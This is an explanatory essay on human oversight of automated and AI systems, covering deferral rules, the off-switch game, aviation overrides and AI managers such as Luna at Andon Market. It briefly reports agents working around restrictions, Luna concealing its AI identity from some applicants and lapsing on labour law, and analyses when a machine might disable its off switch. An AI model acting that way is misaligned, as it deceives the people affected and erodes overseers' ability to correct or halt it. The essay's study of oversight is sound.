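When a system acts too fast or too often for anyone to follow, people can still restrict it beforehand, review some of its work later, or halt it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing agents while configuring them and planning the work. A participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* described naming folders that the AI may not touch and commands it may not run. Claude Code's automated checker is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending confidential data outside the company. To carry out such an action, the user has to leave the automatic mode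 or run the command herself.

Limits protect people mainly from dangers that someone has foreseen. Uber allowed its software to drive only on mapped routes, at no more than 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or snow. The car was within all these limits when it killed Herzberg. After the crash, the company cut the maximum speed to 25 mph. A lower speed helps even with dangers nobody foresaw, because it gives the software and the operator more time to react and makes a collision less severe.

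Making actions reversible has a similar advantage. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, and in more than half of the answers the developers wanted agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions its models took for outside customers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a client. That is still about 8,000 of the almost one million actions in the study's sample, and the estimate relied on an AI model's reading of each case.

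The bank could let its software grant loans by itself but never refuse one. The woman with the van would then get her phone call. If 30 per cent of the 400 daily applicants score above 15 per cent, officers would examine 120 files a day. At ten minutes each, that takes 20 hours, so the bank would need three officers instead of one. It would still save the time officers now spend on the other 280 files.

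Periodic review interrupts people less than constant approval. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred to check in at important milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. But a later review is useful only if the reviewer can understand the work. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) describes earlier research in which developers found an agent's code hard to review and often relied on whether it passed its tests.

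Suppose 2 per cent of the bank software's 400 daily decisions are wrong, and the officer checks a random 48 of them after they have gone out. She would see about one of the day's eight errors, so her checks would do little for the people affected. Over 20 working days, however, she would see 960 files with about 19 errors. If the error rate doubled, she would see about 38 and could tell that something had changed. The bank would have to give her time for this work and expect her to report what she found, since Uber also had recordings to review and hardly anyone watched them.

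Halting a system is simple when little is lost by waiting. If the bank switches off its software, applicants wait for their answers. But Bainbridge noted that an aircraft in the air can't simply shut down and has to be stabilised. An agent that stops halfway through reorganising a database may leave the database worse off than if the agent had finished or never begun, so a supervisor who can halt an agent should also be able to undo what it has already done.

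A supervisor also has to know when to halt the system. Claude Code makes part of that decision automatically by returning to manual approval after its checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The bank could hold all refusals whenever the day's total reached twice the usual number. That would catch a sudden malfunction but would miss an individual unjust refusal, which hardly changes the total. Developers reported in 2026 that agents had worked around restrictions, so a veto depends on the system's compliance as well as the supervisor's attention. Theorists study this problem in a model called the off-switch game.

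## Who decides which of the two decides, and who may overrule whom?

In most of the arrangements so far, the loan officer has the same role for every application. Under traded control, the software decides some applications and she decides others, so someone or something has to assign each one. The permission to assign them is called change authority, and either side can hold it. Some systems also let one side overrule the other in the middle of a task.

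Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction*, studied control of this kind in air traffic towers and drone management. They point out that older models assumed a single automated system, whereas operators now often work with several, which don't always share information. A bank might use one program to check identities, another to score applicants and a third to look for fraud. An officer who doesn't know which program sent her a file, or why, may check the wrong thing.

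### When the machine should hand over a case

The oldest rule for handing over a case, which C. K. Chow studied in 1970, is based only on the machine's confidence in its answer. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and handing over carries a fixed penalty c, the machine should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.3, the machine answers when its confidence is at least 70 per cent and otherwise hands the case over.

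Chow's rule doesn't account for who receives the case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects skin cancer but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues therefore proposed "learning to defer", in which the model also learns where the person is strong and weak. They proved that learning to defer reduces to the older approach when the person's expected error is the same on every case.

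Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule for minimising errors. For a case x, let m(x) be the probability that the machine's best answer is right, and h(x) the probability that the person's answer would be right. If asking her costs c(x), again as a fraction of the cost of a wrong answer, the machine should defer when

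h(x) − m(x) > c(x)

Suppose half of the bank's applicants have a regular income and half an irregular one.

| Applications | Software is right | Officer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Regular income | 95% | 85% |
| Irregular income | 60% | 80% |
| All | 77.5% | 82.5% |

The officer is more accurate overall, but on the regular files she is ten percentage points less accurate than the software. If the software decides those and she decides the rest, the bank gets (95 + 80) / 2 = 87.5 per cent of decisions right, more than either would alone.

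Deferring an irregular file to the officer raises the chance of a correct decision by 20 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if c, the cost of asking divided by the cost of a wrong decision, is below 0.2. If ten minutes of the officer's time costs $10 and a wrong decision costs $200, c is 0.05 and the software should defer. If a wrong decision costs only $40, c is 0.25 and the bank should let the software decide.

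Now suppose the officer doesn't understand the accounts of self-employed people and is right about only 50 per cent of the irregular files. A system following Chow's rule with a 70 per cent threshold would still hand them to her, and the bank's accuracy would fall to 72.5 per cent, which is lower than if the software had decided every file.

### What goes wrong in practice

The software has to identify which files it is bad at. If it sorts a share r of each kind correctly, the bank's accuracy is 72.5 + 15r per cent, assuming that the files it misplaces are no harder than the others. When r is two-thirds, this equals the 82.5 per cent the officer achieves alone. If the software sorts any worse than that, the bank would be more accurate if she decided everything. The woman with the van is easy to sort, because four months without income show up in the data. An applicant with forged but ordinary-looking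 payslips is much harder, because nothing in the data shows that the software's decision may be wrong.

The officer's time is another limit. Of 400 applications a day, 200 would come from people with irregular incomes, and she has time to examine 48 of those. Each one she examines raises the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2, so the bank's accuracy rises only from 77.5 to 79.9 per cent. Examining the rest would add another 7.6 points, but the bank would have to hire more officers.

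To estimate h(x), the bank also needs a record of the officer's decisions and of the right answers, ideally for every kind of file. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) offers a method for choosing which cases to show a person so that a system can learn where that person errs from as few examples as possible. But the bank can't use this method to find out whether the applicants the officer refused would have repaid.

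Even with good records, it matters how engineers train the model. They could train it to predict as well as possible, estimate the person's reliability separately, and let whichever seems more reliable decide each case. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the model is simple. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, the person is perfect on the larger one, and the model can only use a straight line to separate cases with different answers. Training the model on all the cases produces a line that fits neither group. Their method adds "defer" to the model's possible answers and rewards that answer in training whenever the person was right. The model can then defer on the larger group and use its line to fit the smaller one.

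However, such a model depends on the person it was trained with. If the bank's officer resigns, her replacement may be weaker on the files that the software never learned to judge well. Madras and colleagues suggest training on decisions from many people, since people's mistakes tend to follow common patterns, but the resulting model fits each person less closely.

The officer's accuracy may change too. The bank measured her 80 per cent accuracy on a mixture of files, and she may do worse on a whole day of difficult ones. If she no longer sees ordinary applications, she may forget what they look like. Handovers also take time, and an estimate of how well Uber's test operator generally drove wouldn't have applied to an emergency handed to her at the last moment. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work on several of these problems, including missing expert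 answers, uneven workloads and conditions that change over time.

Deferral can also be unfair. Madras and colleagues argue that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should pass her fewer of that group's cases. They tested systems that learned to defer, using simulated human decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. These systems made the combined decisions more accurate, fairer or both, even when the simulated person was biased or inconsistent. A bank that can measure its officers' bias well enough to assign cases this way should probably also try to reduce that bias.

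### Are people or machines better at delegating?

So far the software has chosen which files to hand over. The officer could choose instead, keeping the files she feels sure about and giving the rest to the software. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared both arrangements and found that only delegation by the AI outperformed the AI working alone.

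These figures come from the working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), and may differ slightly from the published ones. The researchers recruited 449 people on Mechanical Turk to classify 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, with ten possible answers for each. The AI was an image classifier from Google. Some participants could press a button to delegate a photograph to the AI, whose overall accuracy they knew. In the reverse condition, the AI delegated a photograph to a person if its confidence was below 71.7 per cent, the average accuracy of people working alone.

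| Who classified the photographs | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Highest possible, if either one's right answer always counted | 89.9% |

The difference in scores between people who could delegate and people who couldn't was small enough to be due to chance. A participant who had delegated every photograph would have scored 77 per cent, three points more than the average delegator. When the AI delegated to people instead, its score rose by ten points, and only 3 of the 146 pairs of AI and person did worse than the AI alone.

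A second experiment, with 453 people, suggests that the explanation isn't a dislike of handing work to a machine. When the researchers advised participants to delegate every photograph they weren't certain about, the share they delegated rose from 13 to 34 per cent, but accuracy rose only from 74.8 to 76.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the rule was enforced automatically, accuracy reached 77.5 per cent, about the same as the AI alone.

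Fügener and colleagues concluded that people lacked metaknowledge, or knowledge of what they know. Among photographs that most people got right, participants felt less certain about the harder ones. Among those that fewer than 70 per cent got right, their certainty had no clear relation to the difficulty. Participants had some sense of their own ability, since they got 87 per cent right when they felt certain and 43 per cent when they felt least certain. But they misjudged the difficult photographs, where delegating well matters most. In a later experiment, telling them the right answer after each photograph made no significant difference.

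The comparison was fair in one respect, because each side had only the other's average accuracy to go on. The AI's advantage therefore came from identifying the photographs it was likely to get wrong. Its confidence scores implied that it would get about 77 of the 100 photographs right, and it did. On blurrier photographs, the AI's accuracy fell to 54 per cent. Delegating to people, who were right 48 per cent of the time, still raised it to about 63 per cent, although the researchers found the best threshold by trying many on the same data.

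However, the 87 per cent was calculated after the experiment. Participants in the reverse condition classified all 100 photographs, and the researchers then worked out what would have happened if the AI had used their answers only for the photographs it was unsure of. The figure therefore leaves out any effect of seeing only hard cases, or of knowing that the AI had delegated them. But *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, describes a study by Hemmer and colleagues in which delegation by an AI improved people's performance and satisfaction whether or not they knew about it.

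Later research supports the view that people delegate according to their beliefs, right or wrong. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who were more confident that the AI would be correct were much more likely to hand decisions to it, while their knowledge of AI had no reliable effect. But the evidence is still limited. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) notes that only a few of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis involved structured delegation of authority.

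People usually have to decide what to delegate to AI agents before the work begins. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that longer autonomous tasks leave users fewer chances to intervene, so more depends on their first instructions and final checks. Someone who misjudges which photographs she can classify loses a few points, but if she misjudges which parts of a week-long project an agent can handle, she may find out only at the end.

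A bank should probably let its software choose most of the files that the officer sees, because software can apply a threshold to its own confidence more consistently than she can. But the software then controls what reaches her, which Fügener and colleagues describe as a loss of human control. If the risk director lowers the confidence threshold far enough, the officer will see no files, although her authority over any file she receives is unchanged. She should therefore be able to take a file that the software hasn't offered, for example when an applicant phones to explain a gap in income.

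### When a machine overrules a person

Aviation offers two well-documented systems that can act against a pilot's wishes. Both follow fixed rules rather than learning from data.

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX so that it would feel to pilots like earlier 737s. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff.

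The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), identified several faults in how MCAS exercised its authority:

- It relied on one sensor, so a single false reading could set it off.
- When a pilot corrected the stabilizer with a switch and then let go, MCAS reset itself and pushed the nose down again five seconds later.
- Each push moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, wherever it already was. Several pushes together could overpower the elevator, the surface at the tail that pilots use to raise the nose.

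The pilots had little chance of working this out. The House report accused Boeing of concealing the existence of MCAS from them, according to KSL's *US House report*. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds, according to Courthouse News, but Fortune (2020) reports that in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation. After the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure for a stabilizer that moves by itself. The second crash came four months later. A way of stopping the machine is of little use if recognising the problem and carrying out the procedure takes longer than the emergency allows.

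The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control from the pilot and pulls the aircraft up when it predicts a crash into the ground. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have fainted in a hard turn. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes a trainee who fainted in flight and survived because the system pulled the aircraft up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. That count comes from a company that sells the system and doesn't include any harm from needless activations, but an unconscious pilot a few seconds from the ground would almost certainly have died without it.

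Auto GCAS and MCAS could both act faster than a pilot, but speed is a good reason to overrule someone only if they can't act in time themselves. An F-16 pilot who faints still has full authority over the aircraft but can't use it, so she loses no usable control when Auto GCAS takes over. The 737 pilots whom MCAS overruled were awake and correctly trying to keep the nose up.

The machine also has to be reliable when it overrules people, and its reliability then may be very different from its reliability overall. Suppose a sensor fails on 10 flights in a million and sets off the system each time, while the danger the system guards against arises on 1 flight in a million. The system would behave correctly on 99.999 per cent of flights, yet 10 of its 11 activations would be wrong. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, which removes many false activations without weakening the response to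 real danger.

How reliable a system must be depends on the harm a false activation can do. An unnecessary climb is usually a nuisance, whereas an unnecessary dive soon after take-off can kill everyone on board. The designers of Auto GCAS still took nuisance activations seriously. According to the FAA VAIL Project's introduction to such systems, avoiding the ground is the lowest of Auto GCAS's three top-level priorities, and the system does nothing if it can't establish that there is a danger or that it is helping. MCAS relied on a single sensor and had no comparable safeguard against false readings from it.

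Pilots should also be able to cancel the machine's action, though letting them override it at any moment can defeat its purpose. The team that tested an early version of Auto GCAS at first allowed this, because pilots insisted on having the final say. Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, said that an override of only 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude, according to an account published by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre. The team then blocked pilots from rolling or turning the aircraft during a recovery. They could still pull the nose up harder, and could always switch the system off with a paddle on the control stick. This keeps a confused pilot from spoiling the recovery by accident, while letting a pilot who is sure that the system is wrong stop it with a single deliberate movement.

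An airliner's collision-avoidance system tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft, but leaves the flying to them. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, pilots often don't follow these instructions exactly as intended, which reduces the safety benefit. Airbus has therefore certified an automatic response on some of its aircraft.

Banks seldom face emergencies of this kind. If the software blocks the loan for the van after the officer approves it, urgency doesn't justify letting the software overrule the officer, because a second officer can review the file the next day without serious harm. In fraud cases, however, a thief can empty an account within seconds, so software may reasonably freeze a payment that an officer has just approved, provided that someone can quickly release it.

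### Would a machine let a person stop it?

The paddle on the F-16's stick works partly because the aircraft's software cannot disconnect it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to analyse when a machine that could disable its off switch would have a reason to leave it alone. In the model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is.

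Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +2 to her with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. If it acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8

If it waits, and she always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one:

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

So the robot does better by letting her decide whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot benefits because it learns something about what she wants from her decision. A robot that treated being switched off as a random event would have no reason to wait.

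People make mistakes, however. If she makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, the value of waiting becomes

0.6 × 2 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 1 × ε = 1.2 − 1.6ε

This falls below 0.8 when ε exceeds 25 per cent, and the robot then does better by acting without her. The condition is the same as in the review formula, with each mistake weighted by its harm. Asking may also take time or effort. Even with a perfect judge, waiting is worth only 0.4 more than acting, so it isn't worthwhile if the time and effort of asking reduce its value by more than that.

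The limit on the person's errors depends heavily on how confident the robot is. If it assigns a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.6 to the action being good, waiting for her decision is worthwhile only if she errs less than about 2.6 per cent of the time. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing from waiting, and loses something if there is any chance that she is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that ignoring the person is sometimes right. For example, they think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to offer the child an off switch.

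They conclude that designers should give machines an accurate sense of their own uncertainty, because an overconfident machine will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be of little use. In their simulations, underconfidence reduced a machine's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

Some criticisms concern the mathematics of the original analysis, part of which assumes that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the person's errors follow a formula in which she rarely gets important choices wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a person with limited reasoning ability who has to communicate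 her preferences, sometimes at a loss to herself. They again find that a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. These papers make the central result more robust, but in them uncertainty is necessary and may not be sufficient.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified a more serious limitation themselves. In their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only by letting her decide. A real machine might have other sources, such as her emails, and could disable the off switch, read them and then decide for itself. The original game also ends after one move. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends it to many steps, and the AI either acts or asks at each one. Its incentive to ask comes from rewards that it learns, not from built-in uncertainty about what the person wants. This is closer to how developers train today's systems, but how well the AI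 defers then depends on how good the rewards are.

The model also assumes that the robot's aim is to benefit the person. A machine with some other aim, however uncertain, has no reason to defer to her judgement about what is good for her. Confidence also weakens the incentive to wait, so the game offers the least protection against a machine that is confidently wrong. A lending system that is certain it should refuse the woman with the van would have no incentive to wait for an officer to ring her.

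Another difficulty is that the robot itself estimates how often the person errs, and it stops deferring when that estimate exceeds the limit. If the estimate is too high, she loses her veto without having done anything wrong, and she may be unable to correct the estimate because the robot no longer listens to her. Even in the toddler example, the car's designers can decide that adults get a switch and small children don't, just as the F-16's engineers decided which of the pilot's movements to block. The machine then has no authority to decide whether a person is competent to stop it.

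## What happens when AI directs people at work?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or dismiss workers. Ride-hailing companies and large warehouses have used it for more than a decade, mostly with fixed rules and statistical models. More recently, AI agents have begun to manage staff too. In the earlier examples, the loan officer had varying degrees of say in decisions about other people, but under algorithmic management the software makes decisions about her.

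### The parts of a supervisor's job

An employer can automate one part of a supervisor's job and leave the rest to people. Employers often automate the assigning of work first. Uber's software picks a driver for each passenger and gives the driver a few seconds to accept the trip. In many warehouses, a handheld scanner shows each worker which shelf to go to next.

Monitoring is also common. A 2022 New York Times investigation, cited by Scientific American, found that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States tracked individual workers' productivity, often in real time. In 2026 Anthropic's economists interviewed staff at 58 American firms, all Anthropic customers. According to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), some of these firms now use AI to measure their employees' performance, and one department head checks every morning how much each person worked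 in each hour.

Rating uses such records to judge workers. Suppose the bank has 20 loan officers who each clear about 100 files a day, and its software sends the slowest one a warning every week. The officers speed up until everyone clears about 120, although nobody at the bank decided that 100 was too few. One of them still gets a warning every week, because the software compares them with each other and not with a fixed standard.

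Software can also set pay, for example by calculating a separate fare for each trip. It can dismiss a worker by closing her account, which ride-hailing companies call deactivation. These powers reinforce each other. A driver who is allowed to decline trips is much less free to do so if the software records each refusal and then offers him fewer trips. The delivery driver whom Doctorow called a reverse centaur was subject to both monitoring and a quota.

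### Pay, safety and autonomy

Ride-hailing drivers gain most clearly from choosing their own hours. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2019) used Uber's data to estimate the lowest pay drivers would accept at different times. It found that drivers earned more than twice as much above that minimum as they would have under less flexible arrangements. Drivers can choose their hours because software matches whoever is on the road with whoever wants a ride, so nobody has to draw up a rota. *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business* (Cramer and Krueger, 2016) also found that the share of working time spent with a passenger in the car was about 30 per cent higher for drivers on Uber's standard service than for taxi drivers.

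The same software can later reduce what drivers earn. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which calculates fares and pay trip by trip. After the change, drivers earned less, waited longer between jobs and found their pay harder to predict, while Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 per cent. On a £20 fare, that cuts the driver's part from £15 to £14.20. The drivers volunteered their data, and other things changed over the same years, such as the number of drivers competing for work, so pricing may not explain the whole decline. But a shortage of passengers alone can't explain the rise in Uber's share.

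These findings are compatible, because a driver can value choosing when to work and still have no influence over the formula the company uses to set his pay.

Warehouse workers sometimes prefer instructions from software. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Workers who received their lists of items from an algorithm thought the process fairer than those who received them from a person, perhaps because workers know that a human supervisor may have favourites. They also picked items roughly 15 to 20 per cent faster.

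The evidence on safety is more worrying. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, compares Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Those with robots had about 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more minor ones, probably because robots take over some dangerous lifting and walking while the remaining human work becomes faster and more repetitive. In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate committee reported that Amazon's own researchers had linked the pace of work to injuries, and that the company had rejected changes they recommended. Amazon replied that later internal analysis had found the research to be wrong. Either way, managers set the pace, and they could use the same scanners with a lower quota.

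### Uber and Ola in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain. The drivers worked in Britain and Portugal, but both companies handled their data through Dutch subsidiaries. Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps gig workers obtain their data, supported the claims. A central question was whether the firms had made solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, because drivers would then be entitled to learn the logic behind them.

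The court counted Uber's assignment of trips and setting of fares as automated decisions. In Ola's case, it counted decisions on work and fares that used drivers' earnings profiles and a "fraud probability score", as well as automatic deductions from drivers' pay. One missed trip costs a driver little, but the software makes such decisions all day, and the driver's income depends on their combined effect.

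The dismissals were harder to classify because people had taken part in them. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. It said that its software only flagged suspicious patterns, and that specialists on its risk team then investigated and had to agree before closing an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021, but the Court of Appeal did not. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications the reviewers had or what they had examined, and nobody had given the drivers a chance to tell their side. The court concluded that the human contribution had been little more than symbolic, so these dismissals also counted as solely automated.

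Uber replied that it was disappointed and maintained that human reviewers had made the decisions. Some of them may have thought carefully, but when a company relies on human review, only the company has the records to prove it. If Uber's reviewers had cleared, say, 30 of every 100 drivers the software flagged, that would have been strong evidence that they exercised judgement. A rule that two people must agree is much weaker evidence, since both can agree with the software.

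The court also rejected the companies' argument that trade secrecy justified withholding the information. Uber still didn't give the drivers a sufficient explanation, and in October 2023 a Dutch court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply in two drivers' cases. A right to an explanation evidently needs penalties to enforce it. A driver may also have been without work for years by the time he learns why he lost his account.

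### A shop with an AI manager

Since 1 April 2026, an AI agent called Luna has run Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles, prints and games. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The company gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models. It chooses the stock, sets prices and plans shifts, and it can see the shop through security cameras. Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

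The attendants' legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the lab's launch post: "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." It also reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, described the lab's businesses as having no human decision-makers. Only the launch post's description can be right about the staff's jobs.

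**Hiring.** Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). When an applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face. But it didn't always volunteer that it was an AI. Luna said it left this out of the advertisement because "it would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants", according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. That is a good argument for disclosure, because applicants want to know anything that would deter them before they accept a job.

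The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking for someone to come in. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on New York Times reporting, describes how Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Employees arrived late 27 times without receiving a warning. Luna also sent them messages late at night and posted one employee's salary in a channel that other employees could read.

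Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, called Luna the most lenient boss she had ever had, but said she had to "boss the boss". Another employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that others described working under an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting".

A lenient AI manager can still be unsafe. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees watched out for it themselves. In June, two visitors tried to buy something while Luna was offline, but the attendant couldn't take cash or a card because nobody had authorised her to.

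**Losses.** Luna's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to TIME figures that NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* repeats. The shop took in about $20,000 over that period, so roughly $59,000 must have left the account. Five months' rent comes to $37,500 and the AI itself cost about $20,000, leaving about $1,300, which could not have covered all the wages and stock. Andon Labs presumably pays some of the bills separately, which would make the shop's real loss larger than the fall in its balance.

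TIME's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on 14 August that the AI boss Luna had fired an employee. Andon Labs announced the dismissal the same day, calling it the first case it knew of in which an AI boss had fired a human. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The dismissal evidently happened in July or earlier, because News Anyway describes a July incident as coming after it.

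Luna had written an employee handbook in the spring. Under its attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness could lead to reduced hours or dismissal. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes the logs of what followed.

| What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Lost track of the handbook and excused each late arrival | Luna |
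| Asked for a search for the handbook and a review of the employee | Andon Labs' staff |
| Proposed a verbal warning, because no formal step was on file | Luna |
| Reported that formal talks with the employee had already taken place | Andon Labs' staff |
| Recommended parting ways, in a conversation that a person should hold | Luna |
| Reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee | Andon Labs' staff, for the legal employer |

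Luna changed its recommendation from a warning to dismissal after the lab's staff gave it a new fact, so the staff did more than remind it. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* also reports that the dismissal followed further prompting. The Next Web reports that Luna had itself issued warnings over several months, but this is hard to reconcile with Luna's note that no formal step was on file. In a later entry, Luna wrote that another incident "reinforces the separation already greenlit", which suggests it thought a person had to approve the dismissal.

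The employee might also have had a decent reply, since the policy counted only unexcused late arrivals and Luna had answered one message about lateness with "no problem at all". A worker whose manager keeps telling her that being late is fine has some reason to believe it. A human manager who had done the same would be in a weak position to cite the handbook afterwards.

Petersson argued that a human boss would have fired the employee much sooner, and that the lab would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical. Andon Labs also replayed the scenario with seven leading models and said most would have done the same. If the replay included the same prompts, it shows how models respond when someone asks them to reconsider an employee and tells them the warnings have failed, but not whether they would start the process without being asked. In the July incident, an employee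 opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna, by then running on a newer model, logged it as "no issue".

The leniency may not last either. According to etailment, Petersson mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more money. A company that chose its AI manager by profit would probably get a less lenient boss than the one Rivera describes.

### AI agents that hire strangers

Luna's employees know which company they work for, but people hired through the website RentAHuman may not. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched the site in February 2026. It lets AI agents hire people for single tasks, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building. People create a profile with their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent can search the profiles through a software connection, book someone and pay in cryptocurrency, or it can post a task with a fixed reward and wait for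 people to apply.

The site reported tens of thousands of registrations within days and hundreds of thousands later. Registering takes a few minutes and commits nobody to anything, so these figures measure curiosity about the idea. There is little early evidence of completed, paid tasks. In *I Tried RentAHuman, Where AI Agents Hired Me to Hype Their AI Startups* (2026), Reece Rogers of WIRED describes offering his services on the site and earning nothing, even after lowering his rate. The offers he found were mostly publicity for AI companies. One agent asked him to deliver flowers to Anthropic's office, which turned out to be a marketing stunt for a start-up.

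Even a completed task wouldn't show that an AI had decided to hire someone, because a person may have told the agent exactly what to order. To count the tasks that agents commissioned on their own initiative, a researcher would need the instructions people gave the agents as well as the site's payment records.

### Is the company still the one in control?

One could argue that in each of these cases a company controls its workers and the AI is only its instrument, as a time clock was in a factory. Uber wrote the pricing formula, Amazon chose the quotas, and Andon Labs pays Luna's staff and can switch Luna off.

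But a human shift manager also works for the company, which sets her targets and can dismiss her, and she still controls her staff. In the same way, the company may control the AI while the AI controls the workers. The reply therefore shows only that the AI has not taken the company's place.

For an AI to control workers as a shift manager does, it must make choices that affect them, and those choices must take effect without anyone at the company having to approve them. A time clock doesn't control workers in this way because it only records. For an AI to control workers *instead of* the company, it would also have to be impossible in practice for anyone at the company to correct or remove the system, perhaps because nobody knows what it is doing or because the business can't run without it.

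| Case | Does the outcome depend on the system's choice? | Does it take effect without approval? | Could the company correct or remove the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber assigns trips and sets fares | Yes, within Uber's formula | Yes | Yes, by changing the formula |
| Uber closes accounts for suspected fraud | Largely, on the court's findings | Formally no | Yes |
| A warehouse sets a fixed quota | No, managers choose the quota | Yes, once they have set it | Yes |
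| Luna plans shifts and grants leave | Yes | Yes | Yes, and Andon Labs sometimes did |
| Luna recommends a dismissal | Partly, after prompts | No | Yes |
| An agent hires through RentAHuman | Depends on its instructions | Often, if it has money to spend | Usually its owner could |

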